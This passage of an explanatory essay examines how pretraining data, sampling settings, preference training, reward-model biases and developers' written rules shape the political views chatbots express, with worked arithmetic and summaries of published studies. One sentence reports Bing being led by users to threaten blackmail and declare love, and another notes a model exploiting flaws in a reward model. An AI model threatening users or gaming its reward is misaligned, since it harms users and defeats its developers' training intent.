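The sum runs over kinds of author, and the context is all the text so far. The first factor is how often that kind of author expresses the view. The second is how likely it is that such an author wrote the context. Nobody programs this sum into a model, and the model may contain nothing like a list of authors. The formula describes the predictions that would get the lowest penalty in pretraining, which a real model only approximates.

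If a prompt gives no hint about its author, the model samples each kind of author in proportion to its share of the corpus, so C appears in 5 per cent of answers. A user who asks once will probably not see C, but a researcher who collects 20 independent answers has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of seeing it at least once. If C never appears in 200 answers to the neutral question, the model is almost certainly not sampling from this mix.

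If the prompt contains wording that is 40 times more likely to come from a holder of C than from anyone else, Bayes' rule multiplies C's 0.05 by 40, which gives 2.00, and leaves A and B with 0.95 between them. C's share of the answers is then 2.00 divided by 2.95, or about 68 per cent, although the corpus has not changed. Three independent clues that each favour C by a factor of 3.4 have nearly the same effect, because their factors multiply. A believer's usual name for an event, a hostile nickname for a politician and a habit of capitalising certain words might be enough.

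Context can also make answers more mainstream. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) explains that developers can get a base model to answer questions by placing a short script before the user's words. His sample script introduces a conversation between a human and "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent". Suppose that holders of C are a quarter as likely as other writers to sound like this agent. C's share then falls from 5 per cent to 1.3 per cent without any post-training. But the choice of speaker causes this drop, and a much narrower corpus could show the same effect.

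A model copies the mix of views among the people who might have written the prompt, which can differ greatly from the mix in the whole corpus.

### Temperature and truncation

At each step a model gives every possible token a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Before the conversion, it divides the scores by the temperature, T, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the three shares of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 are therefore squared, giving 0.49, 0.0625 and 0.0025 before rescaling. C ends up with about 0.45 per cent of the answers, less than a tenth of its 5 per cent share of the text.

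Many systems also discard unlikely tokens. In top-p sampling, the program keeps tokens in order from most to least likely until their combined probability reaches a set level, and drops the rest. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, set the level at 90 per cent when they collected text from 27 models. In the example, A and B together reach 95 per cent, so this setting removes C.

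| Prompt and setting | A | B | C | C at least once in 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, temperature 1 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 64% |
| Neutral, temperature 0.5 | 88.3% | 11.3% | 0.45% | 9% |
| Neutral, temperature 2 | 53.6% | 32.0% | 14.3% | 95% |
| Neutral, temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 73.7% | 26.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Favours C by 40 to 1, temperature 1 | 23.7% | 8.5% | 67.8% | Almost certain |
| Favours C by 40 to 1, temperature 0.5 | 10.8% | 1.4% | 87.9% | Almost certain |

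A low temperature strengthens whichever view already leads in the context, whether or not it is moderate, so a setting that nearly eliminates C after a neutral prompt raises it from 68 to 88 per cent after a loaded one. Truncation works the same way. With the loaded prompt and a top-p of 0.9, C and A together pass the threshold, so the model drops B, which a quarter of the writers hold.

These figures are exact only when one token settles the answer, because temperature acts on each token and not on the opinion as a whole. In longer answers, the result depends on how people word a view as well as how many hold it. Suppose that holders of A open their replies in ten different ways, each used in 7 per cent of all replies, while holders of B all open with one slogan and holders of C with another, and that the opening determines the rest of the answer. At a temperature of 0.5, A's ten openings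 have a combined weight of 10 × 0.07², or 0.049, and B's slogan has a weight of 0.25², or 0.0625. B now supplies 55 per cent of the answers and A only 43 per cent. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so every answer would express B.

At a low temperature, a model could therefore be more likely to produce a much-repeated phrase than a more popular opinion that people express in many ways. This makes it somewhat more important that, as Waight and colleagues found, Chinese state media's scripted phrases recur across millions of web pages.

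### Mean, mode and sample

People sometimes describe a chatbot as giving the average opinion of the internet, which is imprecise. The imprecision does little harm in the example with three views, because most samples are mainstream anyway, but it matters a great deal on a polarised question.

Suppose that, on a five-point scale from −2 to +2, 45 per cent of writers are at each end and the other 10 per cent are in the middle. The mean is 0, the centre of the scale, but a model that samples faithfully gives an extreme answer nine times in ten. The two ends tie as the most common answer. If a few writers change sides, so that the ends have 46 and 44 per cent, a model that always gives the most common answer will give the same extreme answer every time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the middle position's share of the answers from 10 per cent to 2.4 per cent.

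A program trained to predict a position on this scale, with a penalty equal to the square of its error, would settle on the mean, 0. Pretraining uses a logarithmic penalty, which gives a different result. If a model gave the middle position a probability of 0.90 and each end 0.05, its average penalty on these writers would be 2.71. If it matched the true shares, its average penalty would be 0.95. Pretraining therefore pushes a model away from the centre when few people write from there.

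If a chatbot sampled from these writers, it would take strong positions on a question like this, and opposite ones in different conversations. A chatbot that gives every user the same balanced answer is not sampling from them. It could still be drawing on the corpus if the prompt resembled the start of an encyclopedia article, whose author reports what both camps believe. The balance would then come from the conventions of one genre, so adding more encyclopedias to the corpus would strengthen it but adding more people's opinions would not.

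Sampling from a broad mix of text therefore gives mainstream answers where one view dominates or most writers are near the middle, but not where opinion has split. The questions that split opinion are often the political ones on which people most notice that chatbots sound moderate.

### Simulators and summaries

Researchers describe what a language model does with all these authors in two influential ways, which lead to different expectations about how it will respond to fringe prompts.

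In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus distinguishes the model from the characters in its text. The model is a simulator, a general rule for continuing documents, and the characters are "simulacra", which come and go as the text changes. janus compares GPT to an agnostic politician who can voice hardline beliefs convincingly and could argue the opposite case just as easily. janus also proposes that a model trained to predict text can simulate agents with any aims, and that a better predictor is not restricted to predicting more capable agents. If this is right, Hanania's idea that intelligence itself limits how far a model can stray from political reality does not apply to base models, because a more capable base model would write a more convincing extremist.

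*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops the same idea by likening a model more to an improvising performer than to an actor with a script. The model maintains a distribution over the characters that would fit the conversation so far, rather than committing to one role in advance, and each new line narrows the distribution.

They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person answering the questions thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot without a hidden notepad to record a choice only produces answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names one that fits, but it may name a different one if the reply is regenerated. Similarly, a base model that gives view C in one answer may give view A in another, so the first answer did not reveal an opinion it held all along.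 Within a single answer, however, the first few words become part of the context, so the rest tends to stay with the view they express rather than blend several views.

Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a base model has no authentic voice. When users push a chatbot into abuse, they show that the training text included abusive people, but they don't reveal what the model "really" thinks. By the same reasoning, mainstream answers are not the model's true opinion either. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) restates this view and adds that the default character may be something like a helpful assistant, though users can call up a vast range of others.

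In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare language models to market prices and government statistics, which compress a complicated society into something people can use but lose detail. Developers design the models to reproduce the probabilities of text well on average. In the researchers' view, this makes the models most accurate in situations that are common in the training data and least accurate in rare or new ones, which might make culture more homogeneous. They also suggest that people could use the models to draw out and combine the diverse perspectives in the data, and they leave open whether the models will homogenise or fragment society overall.

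Suppose a prompt opens in the voice of someone who believes a secret society runs the world's governments. On the simulator view, a good base model should continue in that voice, with the villains and grievances that fit the theory, about as often as human posts with that opening do. On the summary view, the model should reproduce the voice less faithfully, perhaps by losing the details that distinguish one conspiracy theory from another, or by shifting to a more common kind of text, such as a newspaper feature about conspiracy theorists.

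Kang and colleagues supply the best evidence here for the simulator view. They had open base models of up to 24 billion parameters continue English conversations from their openings, and compared the results with what people had actually written. One of their tests, MAUVE, sorts both sets of texts into clusters by similarity and checks whether the two sets are spread across the clusters in similar proportions. A score of 1 means the two sets are statistically indistinguishable. On Reddit discussions and two collections of chats with AI systems, the base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97. Human writing was also about as predictable to the models as their own output, as one would expect of a faithful sampler.

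Such scores don't rule out a considerable loss of rare views. The clusters reflect general similarity of meaning, so posts for and against a policy could easily fall into the same cluster, and a view's share could drop from 5 to 2.5 per cent without changing the score much. Kang and colleagues also mention a distortion that doesn't quite fit either description. When simulated people fill in personality questionnaires, their traits correlate more strongly than those of real people. If the same happens with opinions, a base model that has inferred one fringe belief from a prompt would attribute too many others to the writer, making the simulated writer more extreme than the people who actually hold that belief.

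DFRLab's tests of Llama 3.1 405B Base offer some support for both the simulator view and the summary view. The model reproduced a Russian state broadcaster's article but nothing from another heavily archived Russian site, though filtering might also explain that absence. Current evidence suggests that the simulator view describes base models better when the prompt is distinctive and the text is well represented in the training data, while the summary view is more plausible for material that appeared there only a few times.

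Neither description carries over directly to finished chatbots. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training aims to give an assistant one consistent voice, so that the personality in its replies no longer depends much on context. Context can still change that personality, though. Shanahan and colleagues recall that in February 2023 users of Microsoft's Bing, which ran on a version of GPT-4, led it to threaten blackmail and declare love, roles its developers had not intended.

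### How models lose rare text

*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) tested something close to the idea that models replace the rare with the popular, and found a different pattern. People often infer that idea from the claim that models are least accurate about rare things.

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so the researchers created a language in which they could calculate it. They trained one model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language. They then trained new models, including several of GPT-2's design, on a million sentences of that output, and compared the new models' probability estimates for 500,000 unseen sentences with the true values. The models generally underestimated the probabilities, especially for rarer sentences. Training on 30 million sentences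 reduced the error, but the improvement eventually levelled off.

The missing probability went to nonsense rather than to the most common sentences. LeBrun and colleagues randomly swapped, deleted, inserted and replaced words, and found that the models gave the scrambled text too much probability. They conclude that language models tend to spread probability too evenly over possible sequences, which is nearly the opposite of a pull towards the centre.

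A rare sentence also doesn't necessarily express a rare opinion. In their artificial language, the ordinary question "so what's going to happen?" had a probability of about one in 36 million, and a slightly odd sentence about fisheries and a financial crisis had a probability of about one in a billion billion. Most such differences come from length and wording, so a mainstream columnist with an original style writes rarer sentences than a conspiracy theorist who repeats a slogan.

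The effect would still work against a fringe view if its holders used unusual language. Suppose a model gives passages supporting C half the probability they should have and passages supporting A and B four-fifths of theirs, with the rest going to nonsense. C's share of the sensible answers then falls from 5 to 3.2 per cent. That loss is small compared with the loss from a low temperature or truncation. Truncation is used largely to keep nonsense out of the output, but it can also remove rare, sensible text.

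These models were small by today's standards, and the result applies to sentences they had not seen. On sentences from its training data, GPT-2 Medium matched the true probabilities almost perfectly after about five passes, and it was as accurate on rare sentences as on common ones. A model may therefore retain a fringe text intact if the text appears many times in its training data, as happened with the Russian broadcaster's article.

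Larger losses can build up when models learn from text that other models wrote. In the three-view example, suppose that a model learns the shares exactly, then writes the next model's training text at a temperature of 0.5. C's share falls from 5 per cent to 0.45 per cent. If the second model also writes at 0.5, C falls to 0.0026 per cent, or about one answer in 39,000. B, which started at 25 per cent, is then at 1.6 per cent, and A has more than 98 per cent. Mixing in some human writing keeps C from disappearing completely. If a tenth of each round's training text has the original shares, C settles at about 0.5 per cent of the text.

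Model collapse is the decline in a model's quality when it learns from model-generated text. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) studied it in small models that learned from their own output for ten rounds. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or 16 copies of a model, pooled what the copies wrote, and used the pool to train the next round. A single model trained on all the text did best at first but deteriorated quickly. Over the full ten rounds, four models performed best on average. The single model's collapse was worse with 350 million parameters than with 125 million.

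Replacing a tenth of the machine-written text with original text in each round slowed the decline, as in the arithmetic above, though the number of distinct models mattered more. Hodel and West measured how well the models predicted human-written articles, not which opinions they expressed. In the main experiment, they also had each model write only its most likely continuations, which removes rare text. Their results make it plausible that rare views are lost over successive generations, particularly if most machine-written text comes from a few similar models, but they do not show that this is happening.

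So far, measurements of actual models over time point the other way. Wright and colleagues had their 27 models, released between late 2022 and 2025, write about 155 topics, and used another model to split the responses into 70 million claims. They were looking for signs of what the researcher Andrew Peterson calls knowledge collapse, in which people get their information through models that offer an ever narrower selection of ideas. Their measure, borrowed from ecology, is the number of equally common claims that would be as diverse as the actual set. Views A, B and C, at 70, 25 and 5 per cent, count as 2.1 views on this measure, and as 1.5 after sampling at a temperature of 0.5.

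The diversity of claims rose over the three years in every family of models except Qwen. Yet all the systems produced less varied claims than the top 40 Google results on the same topics, and larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones. The last finding is a problem for the sampling account, because a larger model generally fits its text more closely and so, if it sampled faithfully, should express rare claims at closer to their rate in that text. But the models had all gone through instruction tuning, which may have reduced the variety. The study also counted factual claims, and a model can mention many facts while supporting only one opinion.

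### When the common answer is false

Even when sampling broad text does moderate fringe views, the mainstream answers it produces may be inaccurate. Shanahan points out that a base model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong" and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" by the same operation, which doesn't distinguish facts from lines in a nursery rhyme. If most writers repeat a falsehood, the most likely completion is that falsehood.

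In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built a test called TruthfulQA, with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One example is what happens to someone who cracks their knuckles a lot, which many people believe causes arthritis. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, but larger models did better on similar questions that didn't involve misconceptions. This suggests that they had learned the popular errors more thoroughly, along with everything else.

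The researchers had chosen many of the questions because GPT-3 tended to get them wrong, so its score is a poor measure of how often it was wrong in general. The models are also several generations old, and GPT-3 had not had the post-training that chatbots now receive. But the test is still good evidence that a model can pick up unsupported views by copying common ones.

The prompt also affected the result. GPT-3 reached 58 per cent only with a preamble that asked for truthful answers, and it did much worse with a plainer one. The weights were the same in both cases, so the preamble must have made the model more likely to answer as a more careful speaker would. Kang and colleagues report, without giving figures, that base models reproduce many typical human mistakes but usually make them less often than people do. A model that exactly copied the public's beliefs would make them just as often.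 The difference could arise because textbooks and encyclopedias make up a larger share of the training text than of most people's reading. It could also arise because models tend to treat a question as the start of a text by someone who knows the answer.

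## How post-training can narrow opinions or shift them

Preference training starts from the base model's mix of views and changes the weight of each. The formula for this change implies that a slight but consistent lean in the ratings can turn a minority view into the chatbot's usual answer, and that raters' preference for familiar wording can remove rare views even if the raters have no opinion about them.

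### The formula for preference training

A chatbot trained only to maximise the reward model's score would end up giving the top-scoring answer every time, even if that answer scored well only because of a flaw in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new model's answers. A setting called β sets the penalty's weight.

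Take a question with a few possible answers, and write q for an answer's old probability, p for its new probability and r for its reward. Training looks for the values of p that maximise

Σ p × r − β × Σ p × ln(p / q)

Now move a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another. The expected reward changes in proportion to the difference between the two rewards. The penalty changes in proportion to β times the difference between the two values of ln(p / q). At the optimum no such move can help, so these changes must cancel for every pair of answers, which means that r − β × ln(p / q) is the same for all of them. Rearranging gives

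new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. DPO aims at the same optimum.

In the example with three views, the base model gives A, B and C in 70, 25 and 5 per cent of its answers. Suppose that B earns 0.2 more reward than the others and β is 0.1. B's weight is multiplied by e², or 7.39, and rises from 0.25 to 1.85, while the combined weight of A and C stays at 0.75. B's share is then 1.85 divided by 2.60, or 71 per cent. A drops to 27 per cent and C to 1.9 per cent. Post-training has shifted the most frequent view from A to B without any change to the corpus or the base model.

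A reward gap of 0.2 is small. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry formula, which puts the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another at 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)). A gap of 0.2 means that raters choose B's answer over A's about 55 per cent of the time. With a β of 1, training would multiply B's odds against A by 55/45. With a β of 0.1, it multiplies them by that ratio to the tenth power, so a preference that would be hard to notice in a sample of ratings can determine what most users read.

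The formula does not inherently favour moderate views. If the fringe view C scored 0.3 higher than the others, which corresponds to raters choosing it 57 per cent of the time, its share would rise from 5 to 51 per cent. But the result still depends on the old probability, so the corpus keeps some influence. In RLHF, the model also learns from its own answers, and it will hardly ever generate a view that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base model, however well that view would have scored.

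Actual training only approximates this optimum. A value of 0.1 is common in published DPO experiments, but the makers of the main commercial chatbots do not disclose their settings, and they often stop training early. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the same formula to show how a temporary bias among raters could pass through the reward model and become more common in a chatbot's answers. According to the paper, the size of this effect in real systems has yet to be measured. The formula shows that a small lean can have a large effect, but not how large that effect has been in any particular product.

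### A taste for familiar text

A model's answers can also narrow when raters favour no view at all. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of the lost variety to what they call typicality bias: people tend to prefer text that sounds familiar. They draw on psychological research which found that people like things more after repeated exposure and more readily believe statements that are easy to process. To measure familiarity, they use the probability that a base model gives to a text, and they write the learned reward as

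reward = true usefulness + α × ln(old probability)

plus a term that is the same for every answer to a question and so has no effect. The number α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for preference training gives

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true usefulness / β)

If several answers are equally useful, only the first factor distinguishes them. Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, which favours answers that were already common. When α equals β, the exponent is 2, and the three views have the same shares as at a temperature of 0.5. Unlike a temperature setting, this change is built into the model's weights.

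| Change made by preference training | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| B earns 0.2 more, β = 0.1 | 27.0% | 71.1% | 1.9% |
| B earns 0.2 more, β = 0.5 | 62.3% | 33.2% | 4.5% |
| C earns 0.3 more, β = 0.1 | 35.8% | 12.8% | 51.4% |
| Typicality bias only, exponent 2 | 88.3% | 11.3% | 0.45% |
| Typicality bias, and B earns 0.2 more, β = 0.1 | 51.3% | 48.4% | 0.3% |

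In the last row, A and B are almost level because the reward favours B and the typicality bias favours A, but both effects reduce C. A fringe view therefore tends to disappear unless raters favour it.

To test whether α is positive, the researchers used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness score, the answer to which a base model gave the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base, another open model. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in familiarity to one above raised an answer's chance of getting the higher rating by 17 to 19 percentage points. In a second check on four preference datasets, five base models gave the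 higher probability to the preferred answer in 52 to 62 per cent of pairs.

This is good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but weaker evidence that they prefer it because it is typical. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer and better organised, and a base model may assign higher probability to clear prose, so part of the measured α could reflect real quality. Raters were also judging general helpfulness, so their ratings don't show how they treat an unfamiliar political opinion.

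The measured values of α also can't go directly into the exponent, because *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06, much smaller than the 6.7 that results from using 0.57 directly. The smaller exponent still matters for long answers, because their probabilities differ enormously. If one answer is a million times as probable as another, an exponent of 1.06 roughly doubles that advantage.

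To restore variety, the researchers ask the model for several answers with their probabilities instead of one answer. A chatbot that tells the same joke about coffee five times in a row will produce five different ones if the user asks for "5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". Across poems, stories and jokes, this raised a measure of variety in meaning by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), human judges gave pairs of jokes 1.83 after the ordinary request and 3.01 after the new one.

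Most of that gain seems to come from asking for a list. The judges gave a score of 2.93 to jokes from a plain request for several jokes, almost as high as when the request also asked for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities did about as well as, or worse than, just asking for all the answers. Giving up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93 per cent of the possibilities when asked only for the answers and 87 per cent when also asked for probabilities.

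Whichever request works better, these results indicate that models can still give many rare answers after preference training. A chatbot may give one view by default and still be able to list the others. This undermines the sampling account's premise that later training preserves the mix of views, because that premise concerns what neutral users receive. It also undermines any claim that post-training erases what the model learned from the corpus.

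Preference training and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example dialogues, may affect variety differently. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning does not inherently narrow a model's output. Depending on the model and the data, the output can be more or less varied than its target, and fine-tuning can correct either error. The paper accepts that preference optimisation reduces diversity. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists several ways to counter this, such as keeping rare, high-quality answers in the preference data or rewarding novelty. Developers could therefore preserve more variety if they wanted to.

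### Raters who disagree

Preference data usually come from many raters, and developers often fit a single reward model to all of them. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer an answer in favour of a policy, 40 per cent prefer an answer against it, and the starting model gives each answer half the time. The reward model learns a reward gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41, between the two answers. At a β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the favourable answer by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so the trained model favours the policy in 98 per cent of its answers. At a β of 1, it would favour the policy in 60 per cent, the same share as the raters.

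Jiancong Xiao and colleagues (2024) called the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse" and proposed replacing the usual penalty with one under which the optimal model gives answers in the same proportions as raters prefer them. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) argued that one reward model cannot represent groups with sufficiently different preferences. Their method learns a separate reward for each group, then trains the chatbot to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not solve this, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the same 60–40 split.

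Pooling favours the majority when there are two answers, but with three it can favour a compromise that few people would choose first. Suppose that 45 per cent of raters rank an answer arguing for one side first, a survey of both sides second and an answer arguing for the other side last. Another 45 per cent have the reverse order, and the remaining 10 per cent put the survey first. Each one-sided answer beats the other half the time. The survey beats either of them 55 per cent of the time, because it is preferred by the 45 per cent who rank that answer last and the 10 per cent who rank the survey first. The pooled reward model therefore scores the survey about 0.2 higher than the others. If the base model started with shares of 45, 10 and 45 per cent, a β of 0.1 would raise the survey's share from 10 to 45 per cent, and a β of 0.05 would raise it to 86 per cent.

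Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that preference learning from a mixed group of raters behaves like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often voters prefer it to the alternatives. Second choices that most voters accept do well under this rule. Post-training can therefore explain moderation in a way that sampling does not, because pooled ratings from a polarised group can produce a balanced answer, while faithful sampling from an equally polarised corpus produces strong answers on both sides.

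Pluralistic alignment aims to make models serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three versions of it. Under Overton pluralism, a model presents the whole range of reasonable answers in each reply. Under steerable pluralism, it adopts a particular perspective when a user asks for one. Under distributional pluralism, its answers match the distribution of views in a stated population. A distributional model would sometimes defend a fringe view in answer to a neutral question, as a model would under the sampling account. An Overton model would give everyone the same survey of opinions and leave out any view its developers considered unreasonable.

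### What reward models favour

The formula implies that changing the reward alone can reverse a model's politics. Gallego (2023) demonstrated this in *ZYN* with GPT-Neo, a base model with 2.7 billion parameters. He trained it on questions about guns from an American opinion survey. For each answer, a second model, Flan-T5-XL, was asked "Is the AI against guns?", and the reward was based on its probability of "yes" relative to "no". In one run Gallego rewarded "yes", and in another he flipped the reward's sign. The average probability that an answer was against guns was 0.39 before training, 0.72 after the first run and 0.14 after the second.

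Both runs began from the same base model, so its training text cannot explain why their opinions differed so much. The experiment was small, with only 20 questions divided between training and testing. The model that supplied the reward also judged the results. Some answers were barely coherent, including one from the pro-gun model that broke off while repeating that it had its "semiautomatics". Gallego showed that a reward can shift a model's stated opinions, but did not show that the resulting models would be usable chatbots.

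More recent work treats political lean as something a developer can adjust. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) scores how conservative or liberal an answer's arguments are, adds that score to the reward, and uses the combined reward to choose the answers on which a new model trains. At the most extreme setting, the choice depends only on political lean. Some candidate answers come from requests with extra instructions, and the researchers remove those instructions before training. The new model therefore trains on one-sided answers paired with ordinary questions that don't ask for a side.

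Few developers would openly build a partisan reward, so unintended political leanings in reward models matter more. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, each pairing a left-leaning statement with a right-leaning one on the same topic and in a similar style. Three open reward models trained on ordinary preference data all gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores.

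Fulay and colleagues then tried to remove the subjective element by training reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four collections: common misconceptions, facts from Wikipedia, school science, and simple facts written by language models. After removing the little political content they found, they trained models of three sizes on each collection. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements still scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left.

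A general link between truth and left-leaning views would not produce the reward models' pattern of preferences, which varied by topic. On taxation, both the models trained on ordinary preferences and those trained on truth preferred right-leaning statements, and the truth-trained models also did so on the death penalty. Left-leaning statements could plausibly have been true more often on climate change, one of the topics where the models trained on ordinary preferences leaned furthest left. That explanation is less plausible for labour unions, where the truth-trained models leaned furthest left, because the disagreement there is largely about values.

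Another possibility is that false statements and right-leaning statements share a stylistic feature, such as more negations. The researchers tested this with a simple model that learns only short word sequences. It reproduced the lean on the collection of facts written by language models but not on the other three collections, so style explains at most part of the result, and the researchers do not identify the cause.

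Another test of reward models produced different results. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score the answer options to 493 American survey questions, converted the scores into percentages and compared these with the answers of 60 social groups. The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. They matched certain religious groups and people with more extreme ideologies less well. Two of the seven, UltraRM and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, were among the three that had leaned left in the earlier study.

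These results are compatible because a reward model can prefer one sentence to another without matching a group's spread of answers over several options. But they suggest that one test is not enough to describe a reward model's politics. The poor match with extreme groups may also be partly an artefact. If a reward model has only weak preferences, its percentages will be fairly even, which makes them closer to a group whose members disagree than to one whose members nearly all choose the same answer.

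Reward models' scores also depend on how answers express certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAssistant's reward model questions about capital cities, with openings such as "I think it's" as the replies. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of confidence 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. The model was trained on human ratings with a far milder bias. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.0 per cent of rejected texts and 4.5 per cent of chosen ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain and doubtful replies implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99 per cent of the time.

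Part of that gap may come from the test, since the replies were only fragments and a good answer shouldn't express doubt about a capital city. Even so, the result complicates the idea that preference training makes chatbots cautious. A reward that penalises doubt would push a model to state the mainstream view flatly, producing fewer fringe answers but also less hedging. If chatbots hedge on politics, something else must reward it, such as pooled ratings from raters who disagree or a developer's rule.

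Not all of these preferences come from the ratings. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that some of the existing model's values survive. They had ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma, score possible one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships. When one developer trained a reward model of each kind on the same preference data, the top answer was "Freedom" for the Llama-based model and "Love" for the Gemma-based one.

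The same difference appeared in the probabilities the underlying base models gave the words, before any post-training. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, the difference reappeared and was hard to remove with more preference data.

One-word answers about love and freedom are very different from opinions on immigration, but the finding makes the two accounts harder to separate. A corpus can influence a chatbot through the reward as well as directly, through the old probabilities in the formula. The finding may also help explain why reward models trained on school science acquired a political lean, since Fulay and colleagues built them on base models already trained on a great deal of political text. Pretraining can therefore partly cause a shift that occurs during post-training.

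### Moderation by written rule

Developers also decide directly how their chatbots should treat contested questions. A written rule affects a chatbot only if it changes the chatbot's training or instructions.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a reward for politically balanced answers. A judge model rates each answer on a scale of political bias from 1 to 5, where 3 means balanced. A balanced answer earns 4 points, a slightly slanted one 2 and a strongly slanted one 1, whichever way it leans. On a separate set of requests, the least helpful answers lose 4 points, so a model cannot do well overall by being unhelpful. What counts as balanced still depends on the judge model.

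Such a rule can make an answer common even if the base model rarely produces it. Suppose only 1 per cent of a base model's answers to a question cover both sides, and grading against the rule gives these answers 0.6 more reward than the rest. At a β of 0.1, the answers covering both sides would make up 80 per cent of all answers after training.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, make an objective point of view the default. The assistant should focus on accuracy and describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support. If a user asks, it should explain any view in its strongest form. On moral questions it should generally give context without taking a stance, but it should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. It should politely correct false claims where the evidence is conclusive.

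The new constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 compares Claude's position to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people with deeply opposed convictions. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally keep its own opinions on heated issues to itself. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if some people will not welcome the answer.

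In November 2025, Anthropic described using reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answers that fit a set of written character traits. One of the traits is to answer so that a reader could not identify Claude as either conservative or liberal. If the training works, the lack of an obvious political position in Claude's answers comes from that reward and is not evidence about the balance of opinion in its training corpus.

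Anthropic released an evaluation at the same time, with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair ask for the same kind of help from opposing political positions, such as an essay supporting each party's health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the model had engaged with both requests equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 96 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 95 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94 per cent, GPT-5 89 per cent and Llama 4 66 per cent. Llama 4's low score is more likely to reflect a real difference than the small gaps among the top four, which don't mean much, particularly since Anthropic designed the test, supplied the grader and entered two of the models.

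Even-handedness in this sense is different from moderation. A model that wrote equally persuasive manifestos for the far left and the far right would pass, and so could one that declined to argue for either. The test also covers only the positions its designers paired. A rare proposal with no place in American party politics, such as choosing legislators by lot, would not normally appear, so ignoring it would not lower a model's score.

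On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not favour what the order calls ideological dogmas, mainly diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them.

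The order covers federal purchases, not what companies sell to the public. But a company might prefer to train one model for all its customers, so the government's terms could also affect the chatbots the public uses. This would be another influence on political answers unrelated to the range of authors in the corpus.

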